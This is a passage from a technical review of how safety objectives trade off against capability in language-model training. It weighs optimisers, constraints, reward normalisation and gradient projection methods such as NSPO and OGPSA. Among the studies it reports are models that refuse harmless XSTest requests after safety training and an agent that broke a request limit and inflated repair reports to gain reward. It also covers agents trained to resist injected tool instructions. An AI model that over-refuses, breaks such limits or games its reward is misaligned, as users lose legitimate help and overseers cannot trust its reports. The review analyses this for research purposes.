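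The optimisers reached different points on the front, so their ranking depended on how much each language counted. MGDA beat PCGrad when French counted for 90 per cent of the final score, but lost to it when the languages counted equally. If safety methods are ranked by an average of safety and capability scores, their ranking could also depend on the weight given to each score.

When Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had far less data, one pair of weights, about 30 and 70 per cent, gave the best results on new text in both languages. Only the sweep of fixed weights found this pair. The specialised optimisers stayed near equal weights and did clearly worse. Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed their training from about 12 steps per second to 5. At a similar speed, a model with four times as many layers, trained on a plain weighted sum of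 the losses, did better on both languages.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested an even simpler baseline, adding the task losses with equal weights, on three image datasets and a simulated robot with 10 or 50 tasks. No specialised optimiser consistently beat this sum once they gave it standard protections against overfitting. On the 50 robot tasks, a run with the sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA took more than a week. Kurin and colleagues suggest that specialised optimisers help partly by preventing overfitting, since they can stop before the sum reaches its minimum. They call this a partial explanation and accept that equal weights may fail in settings they did not test.

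The two papers disagree about how much the weights matter. Both tested a dataset of street scenes in which one task's loss was about ten times as large as the other's. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive, while Xin and colleagues found most of the best models gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. The scale of a safety loss is often arbitrary, so a developer has little reason to assume equal weights will work well.

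More recent work on language models gives mixed results. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) fine-tuned two models on several tasks and compared summing the gradients, alternating between tasks, and a light version of PCGrad. The three methods finished within a couple of points of each other, and none was consistently best. All three kept accuracy on the worst task about ten times as high as training on one task after another did. *Aioli* (Chen, 2024) found that no existing method of adjusting the mixture of training data consistently beat simple stratified sampling, and that some did much worse. Chen's own method, which estimates during training how the mixture affects the losses, beat stratified sampling on all six datasets.

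*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) is evidence in favour of specialised optimisers. It applies gradient projection to each module of a model separately, so that a conflict in one module does not affect the others. This gave the best instruction-following and chat scores on both models tested, ahead of merging separately trained models and normalising the rewards by task. But neither baseline is a sweep of fixed weights, which specialised optimisers failed to beat in translation. Such a sweep takes a lot of compute, and *AutoScale* (2025) calls finding good weights efficiently a major open problem.

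### Outcomes that no fixed weight reaches

Suppose a developer can produce only three models: a helpful one with a primary loss of 0 and a safety loss of 1, a safe one with losses of 1 and 0, and a balanced one with losses of 0.6 and 0.6. All three are Pareto optimal. If the safety loss has weight $\lambda$, their weighted sums are $\lambda$, 1 and $0.6 + 0.6\lambda$. The helpful model has the smallest sum when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the safe model does when $\lambda$ is above 1, so no weight leads to the balanced model.

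Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that such gaps can occur in training. They studied linear networks in which $k$ tasks share a layer of width $q$. If $q$ is at least $k$, every task can reach its own lowest loss at once, so the front is a single point and training with any positive weights reaches it. If the layer is narrower, the tasks compete. For widths of 1 and $k-1$, the attainable outcomes form $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces. Some Pareto optimal outcomes can lie in a valley where surfaces meet. Weighted sums miss these outcomes, which tend to be the balanced ones. In an experiment on real data, specialised optimisers found balanced solutions that weighted sums did not.

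The proof applies only loosely to safety training. With two tasks, the attainable outcomes in this model lie on an ellipse, and weighted sums can reach every point on its Pareto front, so they can miss points only when there are at least three objectives. The single-point result is also too optimistic for safety, because each task in the model has its own output layer, whereas helpfulness and safety are scored on the same answer.

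One way to close a gap is Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted loss instead of the sum. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists it among the methods used for language models. With equal weights, it picks the balanced model, whose larger loss is 0.6, over the helpful and safe models, whose larger loss is 1. Hu, Xian and colleagues propose choosing between models at random instead. Using the helpful model 60 per cent of the time and the safe one 40 per cent gives average losses of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, which is better than the balanced model.

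A language model already samples its answers, so a flexible enough one could imitate this random choice by itself. If it could produce any distribution of answers, weighted sums of average scores would leave no gaps, so gaps in practice come from the limits of the model and its training. A drawback of the random choice is that the model would give its least safe answers 60 per cent of the time.

### Letting a constraint choose the weight

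A developer can set a limit on harm and let training find the weight, as in Safe RLHF. The usual update for the multiplier is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)\big)$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ is its learning rate and the limit on average harm is $-d$. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this to a version of DPO. Starting from a model trained with a fixed weight of 2, the multiplier rose and then fell as harm dropped below the limit, and 20 training steps were enough.

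When Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights, even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved helpfulness and harmlessness less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, if the multiplier settles at $\lambda^*$, training with a fixed weight of $\lambda^*$ has the same best model under a KL penalty. Safe RLHF may have done better because the best weight lies between the seven values tested, or because it helps to change the weight during training, when the model is still far from its optimum. Rerunning the training with the weight fixed at the final multiplier would distinguish these explanations.

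*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports a comparison that favours a fixed weight on safety over a varying one, using a penalty that applies only when an answer's harm score exceeds a threshold. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) moved below the threshold. A weight fixed at 30 brought all answers below it but made many much less helpful, including some that were already safe. The fixed weight was at least three times as large as the varying one, so the comparison shows the effect of the weight's size more than the effect of fixing it.

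A developer who uses a constraint still has to choose between safety and helpfulness. In the DPO experiments, loosening the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless, and the final limit of 1.495 was chosen to balance the two. A strict limit can also push the multiplier, and with it the cost, far above what the developer expected. The multiplier can also fail to settle. If the limit on the safety loss were 0.6 in the example above with the helpful, safe and balanced models, training would select the helpful model whenever $\lambda$ was below 1 and the safe model whenever it was above 1, so it would switch back and forth between them. This is one way the oscillation that Agnihotri describes can arise.

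Once training has converged, the multiplier equals the amount of the primary objective lost for the last unit of harm reduction. If it settles at zero, the constraint does not reduce the primary objective. If it settles at 4, a slightly stricter limit would lower the primary objective by four units per unit of harm removed. Papers that use a constraint could report this number with no extra work. Like the primary loss, however, it does not measure changes in other abilities.

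### How normalising rewards changes the weights

The weight that a developer writes down may not be the one that acts on the model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of answers to each prompt and turns each answer's reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability:

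$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Developers who train with several rewards usually add them up and then normalise the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that for uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have equal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second.

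They saw the effect when training Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. The model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and some of its translations were simple English with no Japanese. Normalising each reward separately before adding them improved both scores slightly from their starting values, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66.

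#### Normalising the total

Dividing the total reward by its standard deviation keeps the balance between rewards within a prompt. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose all the answers to an ordinary request are safe and their helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.1. GRPO multiplies the differences between them by 10. On a dangerous request, suppose safety has a standard deviation of 0.5 and helpfulness again 0.1, with no correlation. The total then has a standard deviation of 0.51, so GRPO multiplies the differences by only about 2. Safety on the dangerous request therefore gets about a fifth of its intended weight relative to helpfulness on the ordinary one.

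The correlation between the safety and helpfulness rewards also affects the size of GRPO's updates. If each reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, their total has a standard deviation of 0.95 when their correlation is 0.8 and 0.32 when it is −0.8. GRPO divides by the total's standard deviation, so its updates are three times as large on prompts where safety and helpfulness conflict as on prompts where they go together.

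CorrGRPO divides by the square root of the summed correlations between rewards, which removes the effect of the rewards' scale but keeps the effect of their correlation. Hu, Jing and colleagues tested it on agents that had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. Each agent got one point for completing the task and one for resisting the attack. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen2.5 7B completed with no attack.

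| Training | AgentDojo (used in training) | Agent Security Bench (new) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 38.1 | 64.8 |
| GRPO | 90.5 | 30.0 |
| CorrGRPO | 85.7 | 59.8 |

Both methods appear to greatly improve the model's ability in the training environment. In the new environment, its ability to do ordinary tasks fell by more than half under GRPO, a drop of 35 points, and by 5 points under CorrGRPO. The training-environment results come from only 21 test cases, but the new-environment results come from 400, so chance cannot explain GRPO's drop. The other two models in the study lost no ability in the new environment under either method. Measuring how much of the loss came from the security reward would require a control trained on task completion alone.

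CorrGRPO's advantage may come from its smaller updates rather than the better balance. With rewards of 0 or 1, its updates are usually at most about half as large as GRPO's, so any KL penalty has relatively more effect and keeps the model closer to the original.

#### Normalising each reward separately

*MO-GRPO* normalises each reward before adding them together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) do the same in *GDPO*, with an extra normalisation over the whole batch. They object that normalising the total discards information. With two answers and two rewards of 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, about −0.7 and 0.7, so an answer that is both helpful and safe gets no larger an advantage than one that is only helpful. Normalising the rewards separately gives −1.4 and 1.4 when the totals are 0 and 2. *BalCapRL* (2026) adds that separate normalisation can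 also distinguish answers with the same weighted total. This is not always desirable, because a developer who chose the weights carefully would want equal totals to count equally.

Separate normalisation replaces the chosen weight with one that depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose four of eight answers are helpful and one is unsafe. The standard deviations are 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety, so the difference between a safe and an unsafe answer counts 1.5 times as much as the difference between a helpful and an unhelpful one. If half of the answers were unsafe, the two differences would count equally. Safety gets more weight as violations become rarer, until a group contains none and safety has no effect. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, shrinks once the model is safe enough.

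Liu and colleagues also found that changing the stated weight can have very little effect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a competition test, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The length reward was so easy to get that the model got it almost every time at all three weights. Overlong answers clearly increased only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

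Length is not a safety objective, but rewarding short answers also lowered accuracy on a harder test. With GRPO and equal weights, accuracy on AIME fell from 55.4 to 50.2 per cent, while accuracy on MATH, an easier test, rose from 93.6 to 94.1. Changing the form of the reward worked better than changing its weight. When short answers earned the length reward only if they were also correct, AIME accuracy under separate normalisation reached 57.7 per cent, above the original model, and the share of overlong answers fell from 85.6 to 12.3 per cent. A developer could similarly reward safety only in answers that are also helpful, but this would not work for requests the model should refuse.

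## Keeping safety updates away from known capabilities

Lowering the weight on a safety loss shrinks its whole update, including the parts that make the model safer. Gradient projection, as in PCGrad, removes only the parts that would disturb another objective. In December 2025 Niu and colleagues proposed a stricter version, null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO), which aims to hold each layer's outputs fixed on a sample of ordinary text during safety training. Their proof that NSPO "preserves the model's original core capabilities" covers less than that phrase suggests.

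### How NSPO works

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices. For each token, a layer receives a list of numbers $k$ and multiplies it by its matrix $W$ to produce the output $Wk$. NSPO borrows its projection from *AlphaEdit* (2024), a method for changing single facts in a model without disturbing others. Before training, it prepares each layer in three steps:

1. Run ordinary text through the original model and record the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $K$.
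2. Compute $KK^\top$ and find its eigenvectors $u_j$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. Each eigenvalue is the sum of $(u_j \cdot k)^2$ over the recorded inputs, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no recorded input has any component in that direction.
3. Collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero into a matrix $\hat U$, and form the projection $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$.

Training then uses GRPO with a safety reward alone, which comes from a classifier of unsafe content, and without a KL penalty. At each step, NSPO replaces the safety gradient $G$ for the layer with $GP$. If the kept eigenvalues are exactly zero, then $PK = 0$ and

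$$(W - \eta\, G P)K = WK$$

so the layer's outputs on the recorded inputs do not change. PCGrad protects a loss only for small steps, but this equation holds for steps of any size. If the developer projects every layer that training changes, each layer also passes the same inputs on to the next, and the whole model behaves as before on the recorded text.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights $(2, 1)$, and all the recorded inputs point along $(1, 0)$. A safety gradient of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$ after projection, and a step of size 0.1 changes the weights to $(2, 0.6)$. The input $(1, 0)$ gives an output of 2 before and after the step.

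A small enough projected step still improves safety if $G\hat U$ is nonzero, because the dot product of $G$ and $GP$ is the squared length of $G\hat U$. If $G\hat U$ is zero, the whole safety gradient lies in protected directions and the model learns nothing from it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

In the same example, the step changes the output for the input $(1, 1)$ from 3 to 2.6. The guarantee covers only the recorded inputs and weighted sums of them, so the output for any other input can change. This can happen even with the recorded prompts. If $K$ contains prompts without answers, the guarantee covers the model's choice of the first answer token, but each token it then writes creates new inputs that the guarantee may not cover.

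The eigenvalues are also not exactly zero in practice. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that $KK^\top$ usually has no zero eigenvalues at all, so an exact version of the method would forbid every update. Niu and colleagues treat eigenvalues below 0.0005 as zero. If $\Delta$ is the total of all the projected updates to a layer, its outputs on the recorded inputs change by

$$\|\Delta K\|^2 = \sum_{j \text{ kept}} \lambda_j \|\Delta u_j\|^2 \le 0.0005\, \|\Delta\|^2$$

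The change is small, at most about 2 per cent of the size of the update, but it grows as training moves the weights further. Liu and colleagues measured this leakage for AlphaEdit, with a cut-off of 0.02, over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. The leakage kept growing and was often larger than for an editing method with no projection. Safety training is a different kind of update, so NSPO may leak much less.

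The bound also applies only to the sample. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that a null space estimated from a finite sample is only approximate. NSPO chose the kept directions because the sample had almost no component along them, so new text of the same kind will tend to have a larger one.

The optimiser creates a third gap. Suppose the recorded inputs point along $(1, 2)$. A projected gradient of $(2, -1)$ is at right angles to them, so a step along it doesn't change the output. But Adam rescales the first step to roughly $(1, -1)$, which does change the output. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that this rescaling made models forget earlier tasks, and fixes the problem by projecting Adam's output instead of its input. Niu and colleagues describe projecting the gradient, so if they then passed it to Adam, their equation does not describe the actual update.

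Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, measured how much this matters by training a small language model on eight kinds of text in turn. In an ordinary version of the test, three projection methods cut a measure of forgetting from 12.6 to between 10.3 and 10.8. In a harder version, where the kinds of text overlapped more, projection methods cut it only from 13.2 to between 12.5 and 12.8. Projection through Adam can therefore do very little on a harder test even if it looks effective on an easy one.

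### What NSPO cost on capability tests

Niu and colleagues trained two models on about 11,000 safety prompts. The table gives their scores in per cent.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, before | After NSPO | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level knowledge | 23.18 | 22.47 | 27.72 | 27.68 |
| AlpacaEval, instruction following | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
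| GSM8K | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench, competition problems | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

The share of harmful requests in HarmBench that led to harmful answers fell from 7.5 to 0.2 per cent for Llama and from 13.8 to 0.5 per cent for Qwen. Qwen lost almost nothing on the capability tests. Llama lost 2.92 points on AlpacaEval, or 3.0 per cent of its original score. Both figures exceed the 2.67 per cent that the text wrongly gives as the largest drop.

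AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model. Llama lost to Alpaca-7B 3.9 per cent of the time before NSPO and 6.8 per cent after it. This drop in performance is about 2.4 standard errors, so it would be significant on its own. But the table contains 14 comparisons, so even if NSPO had no effect, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of at least one drop this large. The one-point rise on GSM8K is less than one standard error, so it isn't evidence of a gain.

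The error bars probably understate how much results vary between training runs. Niu and colleagues describe them as standard deviations over three runs, but on GSM8K nearly all of them match the standard error implied by the number of questions. In the main results, Qwen with NSPO scores 27.68 on SuperGPQA, with a stated deviation of 0.02 points. But 11 other NSPO runs on Qwen, with various settings for $K$, all scored between 28.81 and 29.10, more than a point higher.

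The tests also measure mostly the same abilities that $K$ represents. Niu and colleagues built $K$ from 1,000 samples of common sense, mathematics and code, citing the datasets behind AlpacaEval and GSM8K for the first two. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence about abilities that $K$ does not represent. MMLU is more informative because it covers many academic subjects that are not in $K$. Neither model's MMLU score changed by more than 0.15 points. Llama's AlpacaEval score fell despite the overlap with $K$.

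#### More samples and a different cut-off

A larger sample should protect more and leave less room for safety training. With $KK^\top$ as defined, doubling the number of similar samples doubles every eigenvalue, which has the same effect as halving the cut-off. Niu and colleagues write that capability rose consistently and safety declined as they enlarged the sample. The table shows their results for Qwen, averaged over seven capability tests and six safety tests.

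| Samples in $K$ | Capability score | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.9 | 9.3 |
| 512 | 58.8 | 4.1 |
| 1,024 | 59.3 | 4.9 |
| 1,536 | 59.4 | 4.8 |
| 2,048 | 59.2 | 4.5 |

The first increase fits their description. After that, safety improves slightly, and the last increase lowers capability. Raising the cut-off a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, had similarly small effects, reducing harmful answers from 4.7 to 4.2 per cent and capability from 59.3 to 59.1. The tradeoff may well be real, but differences this small could be noise. Even the smallest sample kept Qwen within 0.1 points of its original capability, so there is little room to measure the benefit of extra protection on this model.

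### How strong the competing methods were

NSPO compares best with methods that did great damage. DPO on safety preferences alone lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 12.9 points. It lowered Qwen's by only 1.0, but Qwen's share of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 13.8 to 18.3 per cent. Safe RLHF made Qwen worse at both math and safety. Its score on MATH fell from 74.8 to 44.6, and its share of harmful answers on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, rose from 3 to 25 per cent.

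When a method designed for safety makes a model less safe, poor tuning is a likely cause. Niu and colleagues ran most of the competing methods with the settings from each method's official code, which other researchers had chosen for other models. For DPO they used a $\beta$ of 0.001, which lets the model move very far from its reference. When comparing NSPO with ordinary GRPO, they tested only one strength of KL penalty, reported as 0.1 in the main text and 0.001 in the appendix. A different strength might have kept capability and improved safety more.

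Tuning may not explain all of the difference between the two models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* used a $\beta$ of 0.2 and a later Llama model, and safety-only DPO again hurt Llama far more than Qwen. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, Llama's score fell from 67.3 to 41.2, while Qwen's fell from 64.3 to 63.2.

NSPO's strongest competitor was BFPO, which trains on helpfulness and safety preferences together. On Llama, BFPO did better than NSPO on six of the seven capability tests, but NSPO did better on six of the seven safety tests.

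### Harmless requests that look dangerous

None of the seven capability tests measures over-refusal. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with NSPO on three models and measures over-refusal with XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The table gives results before and after NSPO, in per cent.

| Model | Harmful answers | Average of three capability tests | Harmless requests answered |
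|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.3 → 6.4 | 24.7 → 24.3 | 92.0 → 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5 → 8.2 | 43.8 → 43.6 | 94.4 → 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.9 → 3.9 | 51.8 → 51.0 | 96.4 → 87.6 |

Scores on the capability tests fell by less than a point, which supports Niu and colleagues' results on the abilities they measured. But the models stopped fully answering 8 to 10 per cent of harmless requests, a loss that those scores do not measure. Wu and colleagues were promoting their own method, and models trained with it answered more of these requests and gave fewer harmful answers. Models trained with NSPO still answered more harmless requests than those trained with any of the other three methods in the comparison.

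*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how safety training can make a model refuse harmless prompts. On three models, 82 to 89 per cent of the squared size of the gradients from harmful prompts lay in a small set of directions associated with refusal. The paper derives a condition under which training on harmful prompts also pushes a harmless prompt towards refusal, and 70 to 84 per cent of the wrongly refused prompts met it. The predicted changes correlated only weakly with the observed ones (0.24 to 0.37), so other causes must also contribute.

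School mathematics and programming problems do little to protect against this, because their inputs are unlike those of harmless questions such as how to kill a computer process. A developer could add such questions to $K$. But requests to kill a process and to kill a person may share many of the same input directions, so protecting the harmless request would remove much of the update that teaches the model to refuse the harmful one. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same limit for AlphaEdit, in which an edit becomes weaker as the new fact's input overlaps more with protected inputs.

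Ponkshe and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to remove harmful behavior by projection. They fine-tuned models on mathematics data mixed with harmful examples, then deleted the part of the update along the directions that safety training had changed most. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced accuracy in mathematics, and did so faster than deleting random directions. They chose directions from changes in weights rather than from a layer's inputs, so their result does not test NSPO directly.

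### Protecting two average losses instead

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, from February 2026, proposes a looser projection called orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). It computes the gradients of two reference losses, one on 200 examples of helpful answers and one on 200 examples of truthful answers. With the columns of $U$ as perpendicular unit vectors spanning these two gradients, the safety update becomes

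$$\tilde g = g_{\text{safe}} - U U^{\top} g_{\text{safe}}$$

OGPSA updates the model in the direction that lowers the safety loss fastest among those that leave both reference losses unchanged to first order. Unlike PCGrad, it removes the part of the safety gradient shared with the reference gradients even when the gradients agree, so it also loses any improvement in the reference losses that the safety step would have brought.

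OGPSA's guarantee is much weaker than NSPO's because it covers two averages rather than the outputs on each token, and it holds only for small steps. The gradients change during training, so OGPSA recomputes them every 30 steps in supervised training and every 5 in DPO. After DPO with gradients computed only once, Qwen scored 1.50 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 1.57 without any projection and 3.35 when the gradients were recomputed regularly.

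The table shows results for supervised safety training followed by DPO. The two safety tests measure resistance to jailbreaks (StrongReject) and refusal of toxic requests (WildChat). Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: before / safety training / with OGPSA | Qwen2.5 7B: before / safety training / with OGPSA |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 56.6 / 99.9 / 94.5 | 44.8 / 95.5 / 97.1 |
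| WildChat | 15.8 / 59.4 / 45.8 | 16.0 / 65.8 / 63.6 |
| IFEval | 67.3 / 43.3 / 57.7 | 64.3 / 51.9 / 64.0 |
| AdvGLUE, altered language tasks | 46.3 / 34.5 / 43.7 | 77.6 / 66.9 / 72.4 |
| MMLU | 71.1 / 69.0 / 70.0 | 73.5 / 72.1 / 70.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.9 / 0.3 / 3.3 | 3.3 / 0.5 / 3.0 |

On Qwen, OGPSA recovered nearly all of a 12-point loss in instruction following at a similar level of safety, which is good evidence that projection can help. But Qwen still lost 5 points on AdvGLUE and 3 on MMLU, compared with only 1 on MMLU after plain safety training. Llama remained almost 10 points below its original IFEval score. Some of its recovery may have come from weaker safety training, since Llama trained with OGPSA refused fewer toxic requests than Llama trained without it.

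The headline summary makes OGPSA's advantage look larger. It averages the percentage change from the original score over ten safety and capability tests, which gives 33.0 for OGPSA and 19.7 for plain safety training on Llama. SimpleQA scores are so low that a rise from 0.3 to 3.3 counts as a huge relative change. SimpleQA alone contributes 15.8 points to OGPSA's 13.2-point lead, so OGPSA would have been behind without it. On Qwen, it contributes 7.5 points of an 8.8-point lead. The ten tests also don't measure over-refusal, because they include only the unsafe requests from XSTest.

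Some evidence suggests that the protection extends beyond the abilities shown in the reference data. Replacing both reference sets with 200 GSM8K mathematics problems during supervised training of Qwen raised the score on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, from 0.8 to 3.4, and the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 57.3 to 60.6. Using only the examples of helpful answers helped much less, with scores of 1.2 and 58.0. A developer therefore cannot easily predict from the content of the reference data which abilities it will protect.

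## When a safety objective improves other abilities

OGPSA prevents any improvement that a safety update would have brought to other abilities. Some researchers expect such improvements to be common. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay from 2024, argues that developers should hope for a tax below zero, where the training that makes a model safer also makes it more capable. Its main evidence is that all the major AI companies, even those that seemed to care little about safety, adopted preference training because it made their models more useful. If safety methods had this effect, no company would have a commercial reason to skip them.

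Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had already made a similar case at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They regarded aligned behaviour as another capability that a large model can learn alongside the rest. Their answer to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no".

The cost of reaching a required level of safety, as defined earlier, cannot be negative. A negative tax is possible because it compares only two particular training runs:

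$$\text{measured tax} = \mathrm{Cap}(\text{primary objective alone}) - \mathrm{Cap}(\text{primary and safety objectives})$$

This is below zero when training on the primary objective alone left some ability undeveloped.

### Three possible mechanisms

The two objectives may draw on shared skills. A model has to understand a request both to answer it and to recognise that it is dangerous, so practice at one may help with the other.

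The safety objective may also act as a regulariser by keeping the model from fitting quirks in the primary data. Suppose the loss on the primary data is $\tfrac{1}{2}z^2$, which is lowest when the parameter $z$ is 0, but the best value for new requests is 0.2. With a safety loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-1)^2$ and a weight of $\lambda$, training ends at $z = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The loss on new requests is 0.02 without the safety objective, zero at a weight of 0.25 and 0.045 at a weight of 1, so the safety objective helps only if its weight is small enough. If the best value for new requests were −0.2, any weight would hurt. Kurin and colleagues attributed some of the success of specialised optimisers to a similar effect. A stronger KL penalty or a shorter training run might produce the same gain, so it need not depend on safety.

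Finally, a large model may have enough spare capacity to learn safety without losing other abilities. Young's geometric theory makes the related prediction that part of the tax shrinks as models grow. But spare capacity can only explain why a model loses nothing, not why it improves.

### Small and large models

Bai and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on preferences for helpful and harmless answers, then averaged their accuracy over seven standard tests. Preference training lowered the scores of the small models and raised those of the two largest (13 and 52 billion parameters) when the prompts contained no worked examples. When the prompts included examples, the two largest models scored about the same as before preference training.

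Since worked examples removed the gain, the training may mostly have taught the large models what kind of answer a test requires, which they can also learn from examples. The programming results also suggest this. Preference training with almost no code in its data improved the larger models' scores on HumanEval, but putting a couple of code examples in the prompt of a model without that training worked slightly better.

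The effect of model size is also hard to interpret. The preference data came mainly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so they resembled the largest model's writing more than the small models'. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the small models' drop in performance.

Bai and colleagues' reward models give more direct evidence of spare capacity. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4 per cent in the smallest model and by 1.5 per cent in the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can apply a different standard to each.

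Larger models do not seem to avoid every cost. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much more often models refuse sensitive questions about 16 countries than harmless ones. Across 17 models, the correlation between this gap and model size was 0.17, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Within two model families, the gap grew with each stage of training, which suggests that how a model is trained matters more than its size.

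### Adding only the safety objective

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of model size by comparing preference-trained models with pretrained ones, so their results cannot show what the harmlessness data contributed. Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment at OpenAI had a matched control, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of the safety objective. The gains it found in science and software engineering are the best evidence so far that a safety objective can improve other abilities.

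Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, made a similar comparison with agents built on Qwen3.5-4B. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs and is allowed to send only a limited number of requests to an outside service. Nothing stops it from exceeding the limit, and doing so lets it finish more work. In training, Shen rewarded one version for the amount of work it did and gave another the same reward minus 1 for any violation. The table gives percentages from 48 attempts in each condition.

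| Measure | Before training | Work reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
| Work done under the strict limit | 67.5 | 90.8 | 68.9 |
| Work done with a higher limit | 83.4 | 99.9 | 96.5 |
| Attempts that finished all the work with a higher limit | 62.5 | 97.9 | 89.6 |

The middle column shows that the work reward made the agent more productive and that the penalty took away a little of that gain. Comparing only the first and last columns would wrongly suggest that safety training made the agent more productive as well as safer. With a higher limit, the agent did 3.4 points less work than without the penalty. It finished everything in 43 attempts instead of 47, a difference that could easily be chance. The much larger gap under the strict limit is not a fair measure of lost ability, because the agent without the penalty did much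 of its extra work by breaking the rules.

In another of Shen's experiments, the penalty improved performance even against the matched control. Shen trained both agents only to repair software and certify the repair, then tested them on the unfamiliar task of allocating resources. With generous permissions, the agent trained with the penalty did 64.6 per cent of the possible work, compared with 57.2 per cent for the control. Under strict permissions, the agent trained with the penalty also committed fewer violations that scored higher than any permitted strategy (27.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 45.2 per cent).

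The penalty may have helped because the repair task's reward depends on reports about the repair. An agent trained on the reward alone learned to improve the reports while repairing less. The penalty made that shortcut unrewarding, so the agent had to learn to do the repairs. This is close to regularisation, except that the penalty corrects a flaw in the reward instead of a quirk in the data. Repeated training runs would show whether the 7-point gain exceeds normal variation between runs.

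Reports without a matched control are harder to interpret. *SafeGRPO* (2025) found that safety training with reinforcement learning improved the general performance of a model that handles images and text, while supervised safety training reduced it. The paper attributes part of the gain to reinforcement learning itself, which tends to cause less forgetting than supervised training.

Selective reporting can also make a mixed result look like a gain. In *ReSI*, two models answered more of the harmless XSTest requests after safety training (up 2.8 and 2.0 percentage points), while two others answered fewer (down 2.8 points each). The average change across the four models was −0.2 points.

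### Safety data in pretraining

If safety and general ability share skills, a model might benefit from learning both from the start. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters by adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. When asked to choose between two actions in such situations, the baseline model chose the misaligned one 45 per cent of the time, while the model trained with the added documents did so 9 per cent of the time. On questions from sources that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

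The table shows capability scores in per cent after all the models had the same further training, which included DPO.

| When the documents were added | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA, physical common sense | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Throughout pretraining | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
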